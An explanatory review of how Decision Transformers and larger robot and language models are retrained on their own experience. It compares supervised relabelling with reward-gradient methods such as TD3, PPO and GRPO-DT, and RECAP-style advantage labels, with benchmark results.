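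*OnDeFog* (Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this missing comparison. It adds the online loop to DeFog, a Decision Transformer that learns offline to cope with lost sensor readings, with both versions trained for the same number of updates. With medium-replay data, the online version did as well or better on Hopper and Walker2d but worse on HalfCheetah. With medium data, it was generally slightly worse on every robot except Hopper. Yotsufuji and colleagues suspect that the model found nothing better than the recordings, so its own episodes lowered the quality of the buffer. This can happen because the loop always deletes the oldest trajectory, even if the new one is worse. The tests involved missing readings, so the results may not apply exactly to the ordinary tasks.

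The comparison with IQL also depends on the amount of online training. When Luo and Zhu trained for longer, IQL reached 103 on Walker2d medium and 118 on Ant medium, while the Online Decision Transformer stayed at 76 and 91. The Online Decision Transformer still led on Hopper medium, 98 to 74. Luo and colleagues had already warned that limited online training favours stable methods over those that improve most. They also noted that the Online Decision Transformer's settings differed from task to task, whereas their TD3 runs used the same settings for every task.

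### Which parts of the method matter

Zheng and colleagues tested several parts of the loop separately, mostly on Hopper medium. The clearest result came from removing relabelling, which made the model level off quickly at a lower return.

Suppose two Hopper episodes return 1,000 and 3,000. With relabelling, they start with those two numbers, and the model can learn which actions led to the higher return. Without it, both start at 7,200. By the end, the worse episode has 6,200 left on its label and the better one 4,200, so the higher number now accompanies the worse behaviour. (Relabelling helps with this supervised loss, but Luo and Zhu found that it destabilises training with policy gradients.)

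Random actions also mattered, though the effect took longer to appear in small models. A small deterministic version began to decline only after 600,000 steps, three times the budget of the main experiment. A larger one improved at first, then quickly became worse and fluctuated, while the random version remained stable at both sizes. This agrees with the theory that a policy needs some variation in its actions to learn from its own records. However, the deterministic version also used a different loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

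The exact exploration target made little difference. Asking for the expert's return rather than twice that changed the final scores by at most about five points, and was slightly better on three of the ten datasets. Much larger targets lowered the return a little and made it more variable. Zheng and colleagues also tried a target that rose with the returns in the buffer, similar to Srivastava and colleagues' 2019 algorithm, but it did worse than a fixed high target.

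Retrained models generally performed best in testing when given the last five steps as context, but on Ant the model did better with only the current step.

### The retrained model hardly responds to its target

After offline training on Hopper medium, the model's return rose with the target until the target reached about 0.85 on the paper's rescaled axis. After retraining, the return levelled off once the target reached about 0.1, so a user who asked for a low return would get almost the same performance as one who asked for a high one.

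Zheng and colleagues explain this by considering what the model trains on once its behaviour has settled. Leaving out the entropy term, it minimises the average of

−log π(a | s, g_real), where a comes from π(· | s, g_online)

Here g_online is the fixed return requested during exploration, and g_real is the return-to-go after relabelling. The model chooses all its new actions in response to g_online, but each action is then labelled with the return that followed it. Training on these labels therefore makes the model act more similarly whichever of those returns is requested. The labels can still matter if different actions lead to different returns, but they carry less information about the actions as the episodes become more alike. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model may be concentrating on a single policy.

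The loss of response to the target return after retraining is a marked change from the original Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues found responded strongly. Even the offline model's actual returns didn't match its targets exactly, though. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) sets out to correct that gap. The evidence for the loss of response after retraining comes from only one dataset.

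The convergence theorem of Douglas and colleagues would predict that the model concentrates on one policy, because conditioning on success has less effect as the policy approaches an optimum. But the model can also settle on a mediocre policy if its episodes no longer contain anything better. Behaviour that stays the same whatever the target return therefore can't show that retraining has succeeded. It does mean that the user can no longer improve the behaviour by asking for a higher return.

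### Which failures these benchmarks can reveal

*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) classifies the standard walking-robot tasks as deterministic and tests separate stochastic versions. Results on the standard tasks therefore can't show whether a Decision Transformer chooses actions that succeeded only by luck, or the damage that relabelling can do in a stochastic environment.

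The experiments are equally uninformative about auto-suggestive delusion, because the model is given the full state. Zheng and colleagues leave the delusions described by Ortega and colleagues for future work.

The benchmarks can reveal problems with return coverage and compounding error, and Hopper's improvement is consistent with a reduction in compounding error. A fall ends a Hopper episode, so a small mistake can lose the rest of the episode's reward. Retraining adds data on the states that the model's own mistakes lead to. Episodes in which it stays upright longer usually earn more and are labeled with higher returns. HalfCheetah's episodes run to full length, so the model has less to gain there from correcting small mistakes. But Walker2d can also fall, and it improved only slightly, so this is at best part of the explanation.

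Predictor-policy incoherence may also be present, since the model can learn to make better later moves than the recorded policies did. A higher normalised score could come from correcting this incoherence, from better coverage or from fewer falls, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The maze results are weak evidence about stitching, because the recordings for the standard mazes already contain many of the test routes.

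Researchers have built versions of these tasks that could test the other failures. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds random rewards to HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives robots a target speed that changes during the episode. The expert sees this speed, but the dataset omits it. Noise resembling wind also affects both states and actions. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed to learn a useful policy under these conditions.

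The Online Decision Transformer can perform much worse outside the standard test conditions. In the 2026 tests with missing sensor readings, the model received the previous reading whenever one was lost, and its performance fell sharply as losses became more frequent. It had retrained on its own actions, but only with complete readings.

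## Why does supervised retraining stall on poor data, and do reward gradients do better?

The Online Decision Transformer did best when it started from recordings of fairly competent behaviour. When Yan and colleagues pretrained it on recordings of random actions, its final normalised score averaged 17.6 across four simulated robots, compared with 73.9 after pretraining on medium and medium-replay data. On HalfCheetah, retraining after the random data brought no improvement. They attribute the problem to the supervised loss and add *reward gradients*, updates that follow an estimate of how reward changes with the action.

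### The model learns the wrong slope

A Decision Transformer learns how the recorded action varies with the return that followed it (∂a/∂R). Improving an action step by step requires a different derivative, ∂R/∂a, which is how the return would change if the action changed slightly.

Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has one state, one step and an action between −1 and 1. The reward is

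r(a) = (a + 1)² if a ≤ 0, and 1 − 2a if a > 0

| Action | Reward | Effect of a slightly larger action |
|---|---|---|
| −0.96 | 0.0016 | Slightly more reward |
| 0 | 1 | Less reward (this is the peak) |
| 0.5 | 0 | Less reward |
| 1 | −1 | Not possible |

Of the 128 recorded actions, 100 are close to −1 and 28 are between 0.5 and 1, so none are at the peak. (The paper's appendix gives the first range as −1 to 0.95, which would include the peak, so this is probably a typo for −0.95.) The best recorded reward is therefore only about 0.0025, while the target return is 1. All the positive rewards in the data come from actions close to −1, so a network given a much higher target may well keep choosing actions there. In the experiment, supervised retraining never found the peak.

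Inverting the network would not give the missing slope, because different actions can earn the same reward. For example, the actions −0.5 and 0.375 both earn a reward of 0.25.

A value-based method instead learns an estimate of the reward for each action. That estimate rises to the right from −0.96 and to the left from 0.75, so following it upwards leads to 0 from either side. DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, found the peak both alone and combined with the supervised loss. All the methods explored with random changes of at most 0.01, so less exploration does not explain the supervised method's failure.

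Relabelling gives the supervised method a little information about nearby actions. Around an action of −0.96, changing the action by 0.01 produces rewards between 0.0009 and 0.0025, and the better actions get the higher labels. But the network would have to extrapolate from differences of about 0.001 between labels to a target of 1. The convergence theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the starting policy sometimes takes the best action.

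### Target returns far above the data

Yan and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which is less convincing. It starts from the limit that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved, under which a model may fall further short of its target when fewer recorded episodes reach it. Yan and colleagues show that this return coverage, α, shrinks quickly once the target exceeds the best recorded return. With high probability, 1/α grows at least as fast as the square of the target if the possible returns can be listed, and as its power of 1.5 if they are continuous and their distribution is smooth enough. The argument rests on Chebyshev's inequality:

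P(return ≥ average + c) ≤ variance / c²

If the recorded returns have an average of 10 and a variance of 25, at most 1% of episodes can return 60 or more, and at most 0.25% can return 110 or more.

The limit doesn't show that the model's actual return must fall as the target rises, as Yan and colleagues conclude, because it is tight only for some worst-case environments. It is also proportional to ε, the environment's departure from determinism, so in a deterministic environment it allows no shortfall if some recorded episodes reached the target, and it doesn't apply if none did. The simulated robots are close to deterministic, and Nguyen and colleagues found that a Decision Transformer's return on Walker2d held steady when the target passed the recorded maximum. The one-state example explains the stall better.

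A more useful result compares the Decision Transformer with AWAC, a method that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high estimated advantage. Suppose that returns follow Laplace distributions, which are symmetric with exponential tails, and that all of them have the same scale σ. For any target above the relevant averages, the reweighting formula then becomes

π(a|s, target) = β(a|s) · exp(A(s,a) / σ)

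where β is the behaviour policy and A(s,a) is the advantage. This is exactly AWAC's update, and the target no longer appears in it, so raising the target further would not help. The assumption is unrealistic, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes the practical difference clear. AWAC can estimate the advantage from ordinary returns, while a Decision Transformer with a distant target has to learn the same weights from the far tail of the distribution, where it has almost no data.

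### Adding a TD3 gradient

The remedy keeps the Online Decision Transformer's loop, including relabelling, and adds one term to the loss at each step:

L = ‖a_t − â_t‖² − 0.1 · Q(s_t, â_t)

The first term pulls the network's output â_t towards the action in the buffer. The second pushes it towards actions with a higher value Q, as estimated by a *critic*, a small separate network whose only inputs are the current state and action. TD3 trains two critics to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action, and uses the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation. After each round of new episodes, the program makes 300 updates to the transformer and 600 to the critics. Adding the critics makes training take about 20% longer.

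Yan and colleagues compared four ways of retraining, with five training runs for each. "TD3 alone" means a Decision Transformer that is pretrained with supervised learning and then retrained using only the TD3 gradient. The table gives average final scores.

| Tasks (number of datasets) | Online Decision Transformer | TD3 alone | Both | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, random data (4) | 17.6 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 22.8 |
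| Walking robots, medium and medium-replay (8) | 73.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 72.5 |
| *All walking robots (12)* | 55.14 | 87.64 | 88.38 | 55.90 |
| Robot hand (12) | 38.73 | 31.85 | 87.84 | 61.14 |
| AntMaze, small and medium (4) | 3.98 | 29.08 | 93.17 | 80.26 |
| AntMaze, large (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.0 |

On the walking robots, nearly all of the improvement comes from the reward gradient, and keeping the supervised loss makes little difference. (The paper's text gives TD3 alone an average of 84.23, but the individual scores average 87.64.) The main exception is Hopper medium, where purely supervised retraining reached 97.84 and combining it with the reward gradient reached 89.07.

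The Adroit robot-hand tasks are harder. A simulated hand with 24 or more controls has to turn a pen, hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball. TD3 alone often erased what the model had learned. On the ball task, after pretraining on expert recordings, the model's score fell from 107.1 to 0.4 with TD3 alone, but ended at 91.4 when TD3 was combined with the supervised loss. Yan and colleagues think that TD3 struggles to recover once exploration leads it to a poor policy. The supervised loss apparently prevents this by keeping the model close enough to working behaviour. Penalising departures from the pretrained policy also prevented forgetting on expert data, but sometimes slowed improvement when the model started from poor data.

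In the large mazes, only IQL reached the goal. When Yan and colleagues replaced the TD3 gradient in their method with one from IQL, the Decision Transformer did much better in those mazes but got stuck on random Hopper data. They suggest that IQL makes better use of recordings but explores less well. IQL also scored higher in simpler mazes where the agent is a moving point, averaging 281.9 against 260.2.

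The advantage of reward gradients shrinks when rewards are less frequent. When the walking robots received rewards only every five steps, the combined method's average fell from 88.4 to 76.3, while the Online Decision Transformer's fell only from 55.1 to 53.4.

Better exploration alone did not make supervised retraining work. Yan and colleagues tried gradually raising the target during retraining on the hand tasks, without success. They also let an expert policy control the start of each episode before the Decision Transformer took over. In hammering, the expert initially controlled the first half of every episode. Supervised retraining still failed to learn hammering, whereas the version with a TD3 gradient learned it without the expert.

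### Why relabelling breaks PPO and GRPO

Yan and colleagues also tried PPO, which became unstable and made the model worse. Luo and Zhu identified relabelling as the cause. PPO reuses each batch of episodes for several updates, during which the policy changes. It corrects for this by weighting each action with an *importance ratio*:

w = π_new(a | s, g) / π_old(a | s, g)

Here g is the return-to-go. A ratio of 1 means the action is as likely now as when the model took it. PPO limits the incentive to move the ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

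Relabelling changes g after the model has acted. Suppose the model is given a target return of 7,200 and takes an action to which it gave a probability of 0.5. The episode returns only 3,000, and with that label the old model would have given the same action a probability of 0.01. If an update raises this to 0.03, the program calculates a ratio of 0.03/0.01, or 3. But the model chose the action with a probability of 0.5, so the correct ratio is 0.03/0.5, or 0.06, and the calculated one is 50 times too large.

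TD3 avoids this problem because its critic evaluates whatever action the network currently outputs, so it doesn't need the probability of the recorded action. For PPO and similar methods, Luo and Zhu leave the original return-to-go in place. When they restored relabelling, the model improved briefly on Hopper and then collapsed, and it never learned the door task.

### How GRPO-DT compares short attempts

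The main method of Luo and Zhu adapts *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which was developed for language models. GRPO generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it needs no critic. A robot's episode can contain a thousand actions, however, and a single score for all of them gives little indication of which ones helped. On Ant, training on whole episodes in this way failed. GRPO-DT therefore compares short attempts that start from the same state:

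1. The model acts for one full episode (five on the hand tasks) with a fixed high target, and the program keeps the 32 most recent episodes.
2. The program picks 16 of these episodes and four starting points in each, favouring states where the model's choice of action varies most.
3. It resets the simulator to each starting point eight times. Each time, the model acts with its usual randomness for 3 to 15 steps, depending on the task, and then continues with its average action for another 30 to 400 steps.
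4. The discounted reward over both parts is the attempt's score. The program subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation.
5. The model trains on the short random part only, becoming more likely to repeat attempts with positive values and less likely to repeat the others.

If four attempts scored 10, 12, 14 and 16, their values would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Because the attempts start from the same state, these differences reflect what the model did next rather than how good its position already was. Training became much less stable when Luo and Zhu mixed attempts from different states in one group.

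Luo and Zhu also calculate one importance ratio for the whole short attempt by multiplying the ratios of its steps. If each of 15 actions has become 2% more likely, the combined ratio is 1.02¹⁵, or about 1.35. This exceeds the upper limit of 1.2 on Hopper, so a successful attempt stops influencing the model sooner than it would with a separate ratio for each step. They found this more reliable, perhaps because it discards outdated attempts quickly.

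The second method, PPO-DT, trains on ordinary episodes and needs no resets. It uses a critic to estimate the advantage of each step and keeps a separate ratio for each action.

### Results and costs

The table gives average final scores over three training runs.

| Tasks (number of datasets) | Offline model | Online Decision Transformer | With TD3 | PPO-DT | GRPO-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, random data (3) | 12.69 | 20.13 | 82.28 | 107.70 | 106.71 |
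| Walking robots, medium and medium-replay (6) | 59.88 | 85.13 | 111.18 | 116.66 | 129.61 |
| Robot hand (6) | 13.59 | 8.06 | 97.93 | 65.20 | 109.18 |
| Small AntMaze (2) | 57.50 | 76.54 | 99.53 | 23.50 | 96.89 |

On the robot hand, supervised retraining made the model worse. The decline came mainly from the two pen datasets, where scores fell from 43.3 to 16.2 and from 33.1 to 19.8. All three methods with reward gradients improved the average considerably, although PPO-DT was unreliable. It learned nothing on one door dataset, and its score on the simplest AntMaze task fell from 50 to 0.

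The difference between supervised retraining and reward gradients on random data is too large to attribute to chance, even with only three training runs, especially since Yan and colleagues found a similar difference with five. The ranking among the reward-gradient methods is less certain. GRPO-DT's scores had a standard deviation of 33 points on random Walker2d data, and its average on Hopper medium-replay was 83.6, below the supervised method's 87.7. Luo and Zhu left out HalfCheetah, the ball task, and the medium and large mazes, so we don't know how GRPO-DT performs on the large mazes, where the TD3 combination had failed.

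The baselines also vary between papers. On the simplest AntMaze task, the Online Decision Transformer's final score was 89.27 in Luo and Zhu's tests but 15.92 in Yan and colleagues' tests, although both used the same code. The original 2022 result was 88.5. It is therefore doubtful that supervised retraining fails on AntMaze, but both papers report that it fails on random data.

GRPO-DT's results also required far more experience. Each iteration runs 512 short attempts (16 × 4 × 8), and on Hopper each can last 415 steps, so one iteration can take about 212,000 steps. That is more than the entire online budget in the 2022 experiments. Luo and Zhu estimate that their methods use several to tens of times more interaction than the others. In return, GRPO-DT makes about 38 times fewer gradient updates per iteration. This trade-off works well in a fast simulator but poorly on a real robot, where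 every step takes time and causes wear.

Resets are also an obstacle outside a simulator, because nobody can return a falling robot to exactly the same position and speed eight times. Luo and Zhu therefore tested a version that needs no resets, in which a TD3 critic scores eight possible actions in each state. It performed well, but they tested it only on Ant medium-replay. For physical systems, the TD3 combination currently has the broader evidence, and it needs neither resets nor as much interaction.

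No approach has become standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, calls adapting sequence-model policies after deployment an open question, and in June Yotsufuji and colleagues were still building on the supervised loop with relabelling.

### Does the target return still matter?

GRPO-DT keeps the Decision Transformer's inputs, but its training does little to make the model use the target. The target is the same in every training episode, and training scores each attempt only by the reward it earned, not by how close that reward came to the target. In most tasks, Luo and Zhu also cut the context to a single step during retraining. The result is close to an ordinary policy with one extra input, a number that falls as the robot earns reward. Luo and Zhu report no test of how the retrained model responds to other targets.

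A related experiment suggests that it would ignore them. In *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, Lorenc and Neruda (2025) trained ten Decision Transformers from scratch to control the Humanoid robot, always with a target return of 7,000. Their method makes many randomly altered copies of the network, measures the return of each, and shifts the weights towards the more successful copies. They then tested the trained models with other targets.

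| Target return | Median return achieved |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 8,447 |
| 0 | 8,440 |
| 7,000 | 8,370 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,354 |

The target made no significant difference. Lorenc and Neruda explain that this kind of training doesn't push the model to respond to it. They propose varying the target and scoring each copy by how closely its return matches, but they did not test this. They also tried the Online Decision Transformer's loop without pretraining and found that it could not improve efficiently, while TD3 could train a Decision Transformer from scratch.

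The TD3 combination probably preserves more of the original behaviour, because the supervised term still trains on relabelled returns. But its critic doesn't take the return-to-go as input, so the added term favours the same high-value actions whatever return the user requests. Purely supervised retraining isn't clearly better for users who want to control the return, since the Online Decision Transformer also stopped responding to most targets after retraining on Hopper.

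A user who only wants the highest reward may not need this control. Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, trained transformers online with TD3, SAC and PPO, without target returns or recordings, and achieved competitive results on a range of control tasks. Past and present observations were enough when they included the full state, but past actions and rewards also helped when the researchers hid the robot's speed.

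Training the model to maximize average reward, instead of to match a target return, should also change how it treats lucky outcomes. In the gambling environment, a model conditioned on a return of 5 always takes the large gamble, and supervised retraining never corrects this. If the model instead starts by choosing at random, its average reward is −2.17. Both gambles average less than that, so a reward gradient makes them less likely and the safe action more likely. But a model that already takes the large gamble every time has no other results to compare, so it still needs some exploration. The benchmarks above are too close to deterministic to test this advantage.

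Target returns can still be useful for generating varied candidate actions. *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) runs the same model with several target returns in parallel, each producing one candidate. A critic estimates the value of each candidate over the next few steps, and the program carries out the one with the highest estimate. The model also trains with critic-based terms, first on the recorded data and then online, where relabelling continues.

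Across 12 walking and maze datasets, this value-guided method averaged 94.4 after online training, compared with 75.1 for the Online Decision Transformer. But it already led by 27 points before online training, 81.4 to 54.5, and it gained less from that training, 13 points compared with 21. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a critic helps during offline training than that the method improves retraining. The comparison leaves out random data and the methods of Yan and colleagues and of Luo and Zhu. The paper's tables also give different offline scores for the same maze, 30 in one and 20 in the other.

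## Does learning from their own experience also improve large robot and language models?

The experiments described so far used small networks, almost all in simulation. Developers now apply the same loop of acting, recording and retraining to robot models with billions of parameters and to language models. Most published robot tests report large gains, although a careful study from November 2026 found none. Language models also improve, partly for a reason unrelated to real outcomes.

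### RECAP: asking for a positive advantage

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. It usually learns by imitating people who operate robots by remote control. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, retrained such a model on its own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Each round of their method, RECAP, has four steps:

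1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network trains on all the attempts and demonstrations so far. Every step costs 1 and a failure costs a large extra amount, so in successful attempts the network learns to predict how many steps remain.
3. A program uses these predictions to estimate each recorded action's advantage and labels the action "positive" or "negative". Expert corrections always count as positive.
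4. The robot model trains to predict the recorded actions from the images, the instruction and the label. At deployment, the label is normally positive.

The advantage compares what happened over the next 50 steps, which is one second of movement, with what the value network V expected:

advantage = rewards over 50 steps + V(state after 50 steps) − V(current state)

Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take 300 more steps, so V is −300. If it predicts 230 more steps one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the robot has saved 20 steps. If it predicts 270 instead, the advantage is −20. The researchers usually set the threshold for a positive label so that about 40% of the robot's new data exceeded it. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they set it so that only about 10% did.

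A return-to-go credits an action with everything that happened until the end of the episode. The advantage counts only one second of real events, then uses a value network's estimate of the average outcome from there, so later luck doesn't affect it. Physical Intelligence's summary of its research, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that grasps part of an espresso machine at the wrong angle and later cannot insert it. A good value network lowers its estimate at the grasp, so the label identifies the action that caused the failure.

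Luck within the 50 steps can still affect the labels, however. In the gambling environment, the whole episode fits inside that window. If "positive" means better than the average reward of −2.17, winning gambles are labeled positive, and a model trained on those labels gambles half the time.

Conditioning on advantage also avoids asking the model for a return it can't reach. A return of 10 may never have followed the current state in the training data, but the data contain many positive examples for each task. However, the value network averages over demonstrations and older versions of the robot model, so it judges an action as if the demonstrators or those older versions, rather than the current model, would finish the task. Predictor-policy incoherence can therefore still occur. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a value estimate for the current policy could be better, but they found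 theirs simple and reliable.

The model can also favour positive actions more strongly than the data do. Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the same network learns both the ordinary policy and the conditioned one, which a program can combine:

new policy ∝ π(a|o) · [π(a|o, positive) / π(a|o)]^β

Here o is what the robot observes. With β = 1, this is ordinary conditioning on a positive label. Suppose one of two actions makes up 30% of the data but 60% of the positive data. The model chooses it 60% of the time with β = 1 and 84% of the time with β = 2. Large values of β can push movements to extremes, so Amin and colleagues mostly relied on the threshold instead.

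### What RECAP achieved

The main comparison started with a model already trained on demonstrations of each task. Adding the robot's own attempts and the experts' corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, where the researchers scored only button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

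Two experiments isolated the effect of the robot's own attempts by leaving out the corrections. In the first, four robots collected 300 attempts per round at folding T-shirts and shorts. After two rounds, successes per hour had risen by 50%. In the second, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position from which the earlier model often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%.

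Progress was less steady on the box task. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second. Each round added 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with corrections.

At folding T-shirts and shorts, RECAP clearly beat PPO and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trained on the same data. AWR imitates high-advantage actions more strongly and largely ignores the rest. The comparison is not fully controlled, because PPO and AWR both started from a model that had never trained with advantage labels. PPO also had to learn from stored attempts, although it works best with fresh ones, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform with a fast simulator.

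### Do other robots show the same gain?

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) tested whether robot models improve by learning from their own attempts, using a cheap robot arm that moves a chess king between two named squares. They ran most of the study in simulation, where they could give every model 1,000 trials. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations succeeded 32% of the time, and one trained on 10,000 succeeded 60% of the time. They then recorded 1,000 attempts by the first model and 10,000 by the second, and trained new models on both the demonstrations and the attempts.

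No method clearly beat training on the demonstrations alone. Adding only the successful attempts gained about three points at two intermediate training lengths and nothing at the longest. Adding all attempts with RECAP-style labels made no measurable difference, even though the model had learned to use the labels. It succeeded 30% of the time when prompted for positive actions and 24% when prompted for negative ones. Neither corrections from an automatic coach nor a small extra network trained with PPO gave a consistent gain.

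This experiment covered one task, with a single training run per setting, and it left out RECAP's human corrections and its pretraining with advantage labels. The data mixture may also have hidden a small gain. At a 32% success rate, 1,000 attempts yield about 320 successes, which make up only about a quarter of the episodes when added to 1,000 demonstrations.

Theory suggests another reason. The gain from success conditioning depends on how much the policy's choices vary and how much that variation affects success, and Kripner and Straka observed that their trained models' movements varied less than the demonstrator's. A robot that always grasps the king in nearly the same way produces few better grasps to imitate. Kripner and Straka did not test this explanation.

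The value network is another weak point because it can memorise the outcomes of attempts if it trains on the same ones it later scores. *SimPT* (2026) describes a version of RECAP that trains five value networks, each on four-fifths of the data, uses each one to score the remaining fifth, and then smooths the estimates over time. On a real cable-insertion task, this version succeeded in 24 of 25 scenarios. Standard RECAP succeeded in 18, all of which the new version also solved. If the two methods were equally good, all six differences would favour the same one only about 3% of the time. Kripner and Straka tried a similar split without success, so better labels are not always enough.

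The largest robot experiment, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), uses no advantage labels. Up to 96 robots share one model, which learns to imitate only successful attempts. When a robot fails, the program takes about three seconds of observations from just before the end of the attempt, finds the most similar moments in successful attempts, and trains the model on those more often. Each robot can therefore learn from another robot's success in a situation where it failed.

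On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, reducing failures from 25 to 2 in 120 trials. Across five tasks, final success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% on robots that had not contributed training data. The starting model had already learned from demonstrations and human corrections, but the later training used no new expert actions. People still reset the scenes and labelled the outcomes.

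*Learning to Fold* (2026), an independent prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding competition, combined AWR with RECAP-style labels. The result shows that others can use the approach, but it does not show how much the labels contributed.

### Improving an action before imitating it

RECAP and filtered imitation both copy actions that the robot has already taken. *Policy Agnostic RL* (Mark, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a critic to find better ones. For each recorded state, the policy proposes several actions, and the program keeps those that the critic rates highest. It then adjusts each one slightly to raise the critic's rating and trains the policy to imitate the result. The critic's gradient is used to change the actions rather than the policy's weights, so the policy can be trained with ordinary supervised learning, and the method works for almost any kind of policy.

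They applied this to OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, on a task for which it had no demonstrations. The model first made 50 attempts, which took about an hour and provided data to train the critic. After another 40 minutes of practice and retraining, the model's success rate rose from 40% to 70%.

Another experiment compares the main options directly, using a smaller model that learned from ten demonstrations to put a cup on a drying rack and succeeded half the time. Repeatedly imitating its own successes left its success rate at 50%, while the critic-based method raised the rate from 55% to 90%.

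| Task | Before learning from own attempts | After imitating own successes | With a critic or advantage labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on rack | 50–55% | 50% | 90% |
| Chess king, simulated | 32% or 60% | No measurable gain | No measurable gain |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 98.3% | – |

Filtered imitation failed on two tasks and worked very well on the third, which had far more robots, repeated rounds and a way to focus on weak points. The tasks and models differ too much to say which of these differences mattered. A critic is not always necessary, but the cup experiment suggests it can help when a robot has only a few successes to copy.

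In simulation, Mark and colleagues also trained transformers that are closely related to the Decision Transformer because they output each action as a series of tokens. On three kitchen tasks, the transformers' average score rose from 28 to 90 after 1,000 episodes, while the score of a simpler network with the same type of critic rose from 38 to 71.

The method also scored 95 and 98 in the large AntMaze layouts, where a Decision Transformer with a TD3 gradient had never reached the goal. A simple policy trained with Cal-QL, the method used to train the critic, scored 95 and 90, so most of that success probably comes from Cal-QL.

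Retraining the whole model may not be necessary either. *RL Token* (2026) describes freezing the large model and training a small policy and critic on a compressed summary of the large model's observations, while keeping the small policy's actions close to the large model's. Physical Intelligence reports that this improves performance on precise tasks with a few hours of data.

### Why luck matters less for language models

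Language-model developers often let a model answer many questions, keep the correct answers and fine-tune the model on them. Russo treats this as success conditioning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and success means the finished answer is correct.

The environment is deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. If the grader is consistent too, a correct answer succeeds every time the model repeats it, and exact conditioning again keeps the successes in their original proportions:

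P₊(answer | question) = P(answer | question) / P(correct | question) for correct answers, and 0 for all others

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 8% of the time, another correct answer 2% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. After one exact round, it gives the first correct answer 80% of the time and the second 20%, so it is never wrong on that question. Predictor-policy incoherence then doesn't reduce its performance there either.

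Real models fall short of this because they must generalise to new questions and because they produce no correct answer to imitate for some questions. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 44% chance of getting all 16 of its attempts at a question wrong. Reinforcement learning can have the same problem. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses VeriFree, a reward based on the probability that the model gives to a reference answer. If that probability starts near zero, the model learns nothing.

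Luck again affects the outcome if the model uses a tool with unpredictable results, talks to a person, or is graded inconsistently. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer, and a filter that checks only the answer will keep that reasoning.

### Online data help even without new facts

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) show in a controlled experiment that a model's own samples can help even when nobody checks them against reality. They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one. They compared two versions of the training, both using *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

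The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. The online version first used those comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores a whole summary. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both versions started from the same model and used the same settings.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from the online version. The online version's advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of human data. A second pass over the offline data did not close the gap, so extra training alone does not explain it.

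The result is surprising because the reward model was trained only on comparisons that the offline version also had. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two versions would reach the same policy if training found the exact optimum and the reward model and language model could express the same preferences. The difference must come from how real networks learn from limited data.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

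Retraining shows a robot what happens after its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence considers the lack of this experience the main reason imitation is not enough. The company expects the problem to be smaller for a language model that only produces a fixed text. Swamy and colleagues raise a similar doubt, because a model that cannot go back has little chance to recover from a mistake.

The language-model experiments suggest that more of the model's own text is not enough. The online version hardly improved when the set of posts it practised on was nearly tripled. The robot results suggest the same. Imitating its own successes did not help the robot with the cup, and corrections in states that the chess robot itself reached gave no consistent gain. Training data may still need to cover the situations a model reaches, but the model also needs useful information about what to do in them.

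The summarisation experiment cannot test whether retraining helps by removing hidden-information errors, because the reward model contains only information learned from the original comparisons. The improvement is therefore not evidence that retraining corrects auto-suggestive delusion in language models.

Fine-tuning only on correct answers can preserve the error, just as keeping only the successful attempts would in the box game. A direct test would train some large models on all their attempts and others only on the successes, then compare predicted and actual success rates, as Douglas and colleagues did with their small padlock model. The robot studies above did not include this comparison. The chess cameras probably show everything the robot needs, so the chess experiment may have had few such errors to remove.

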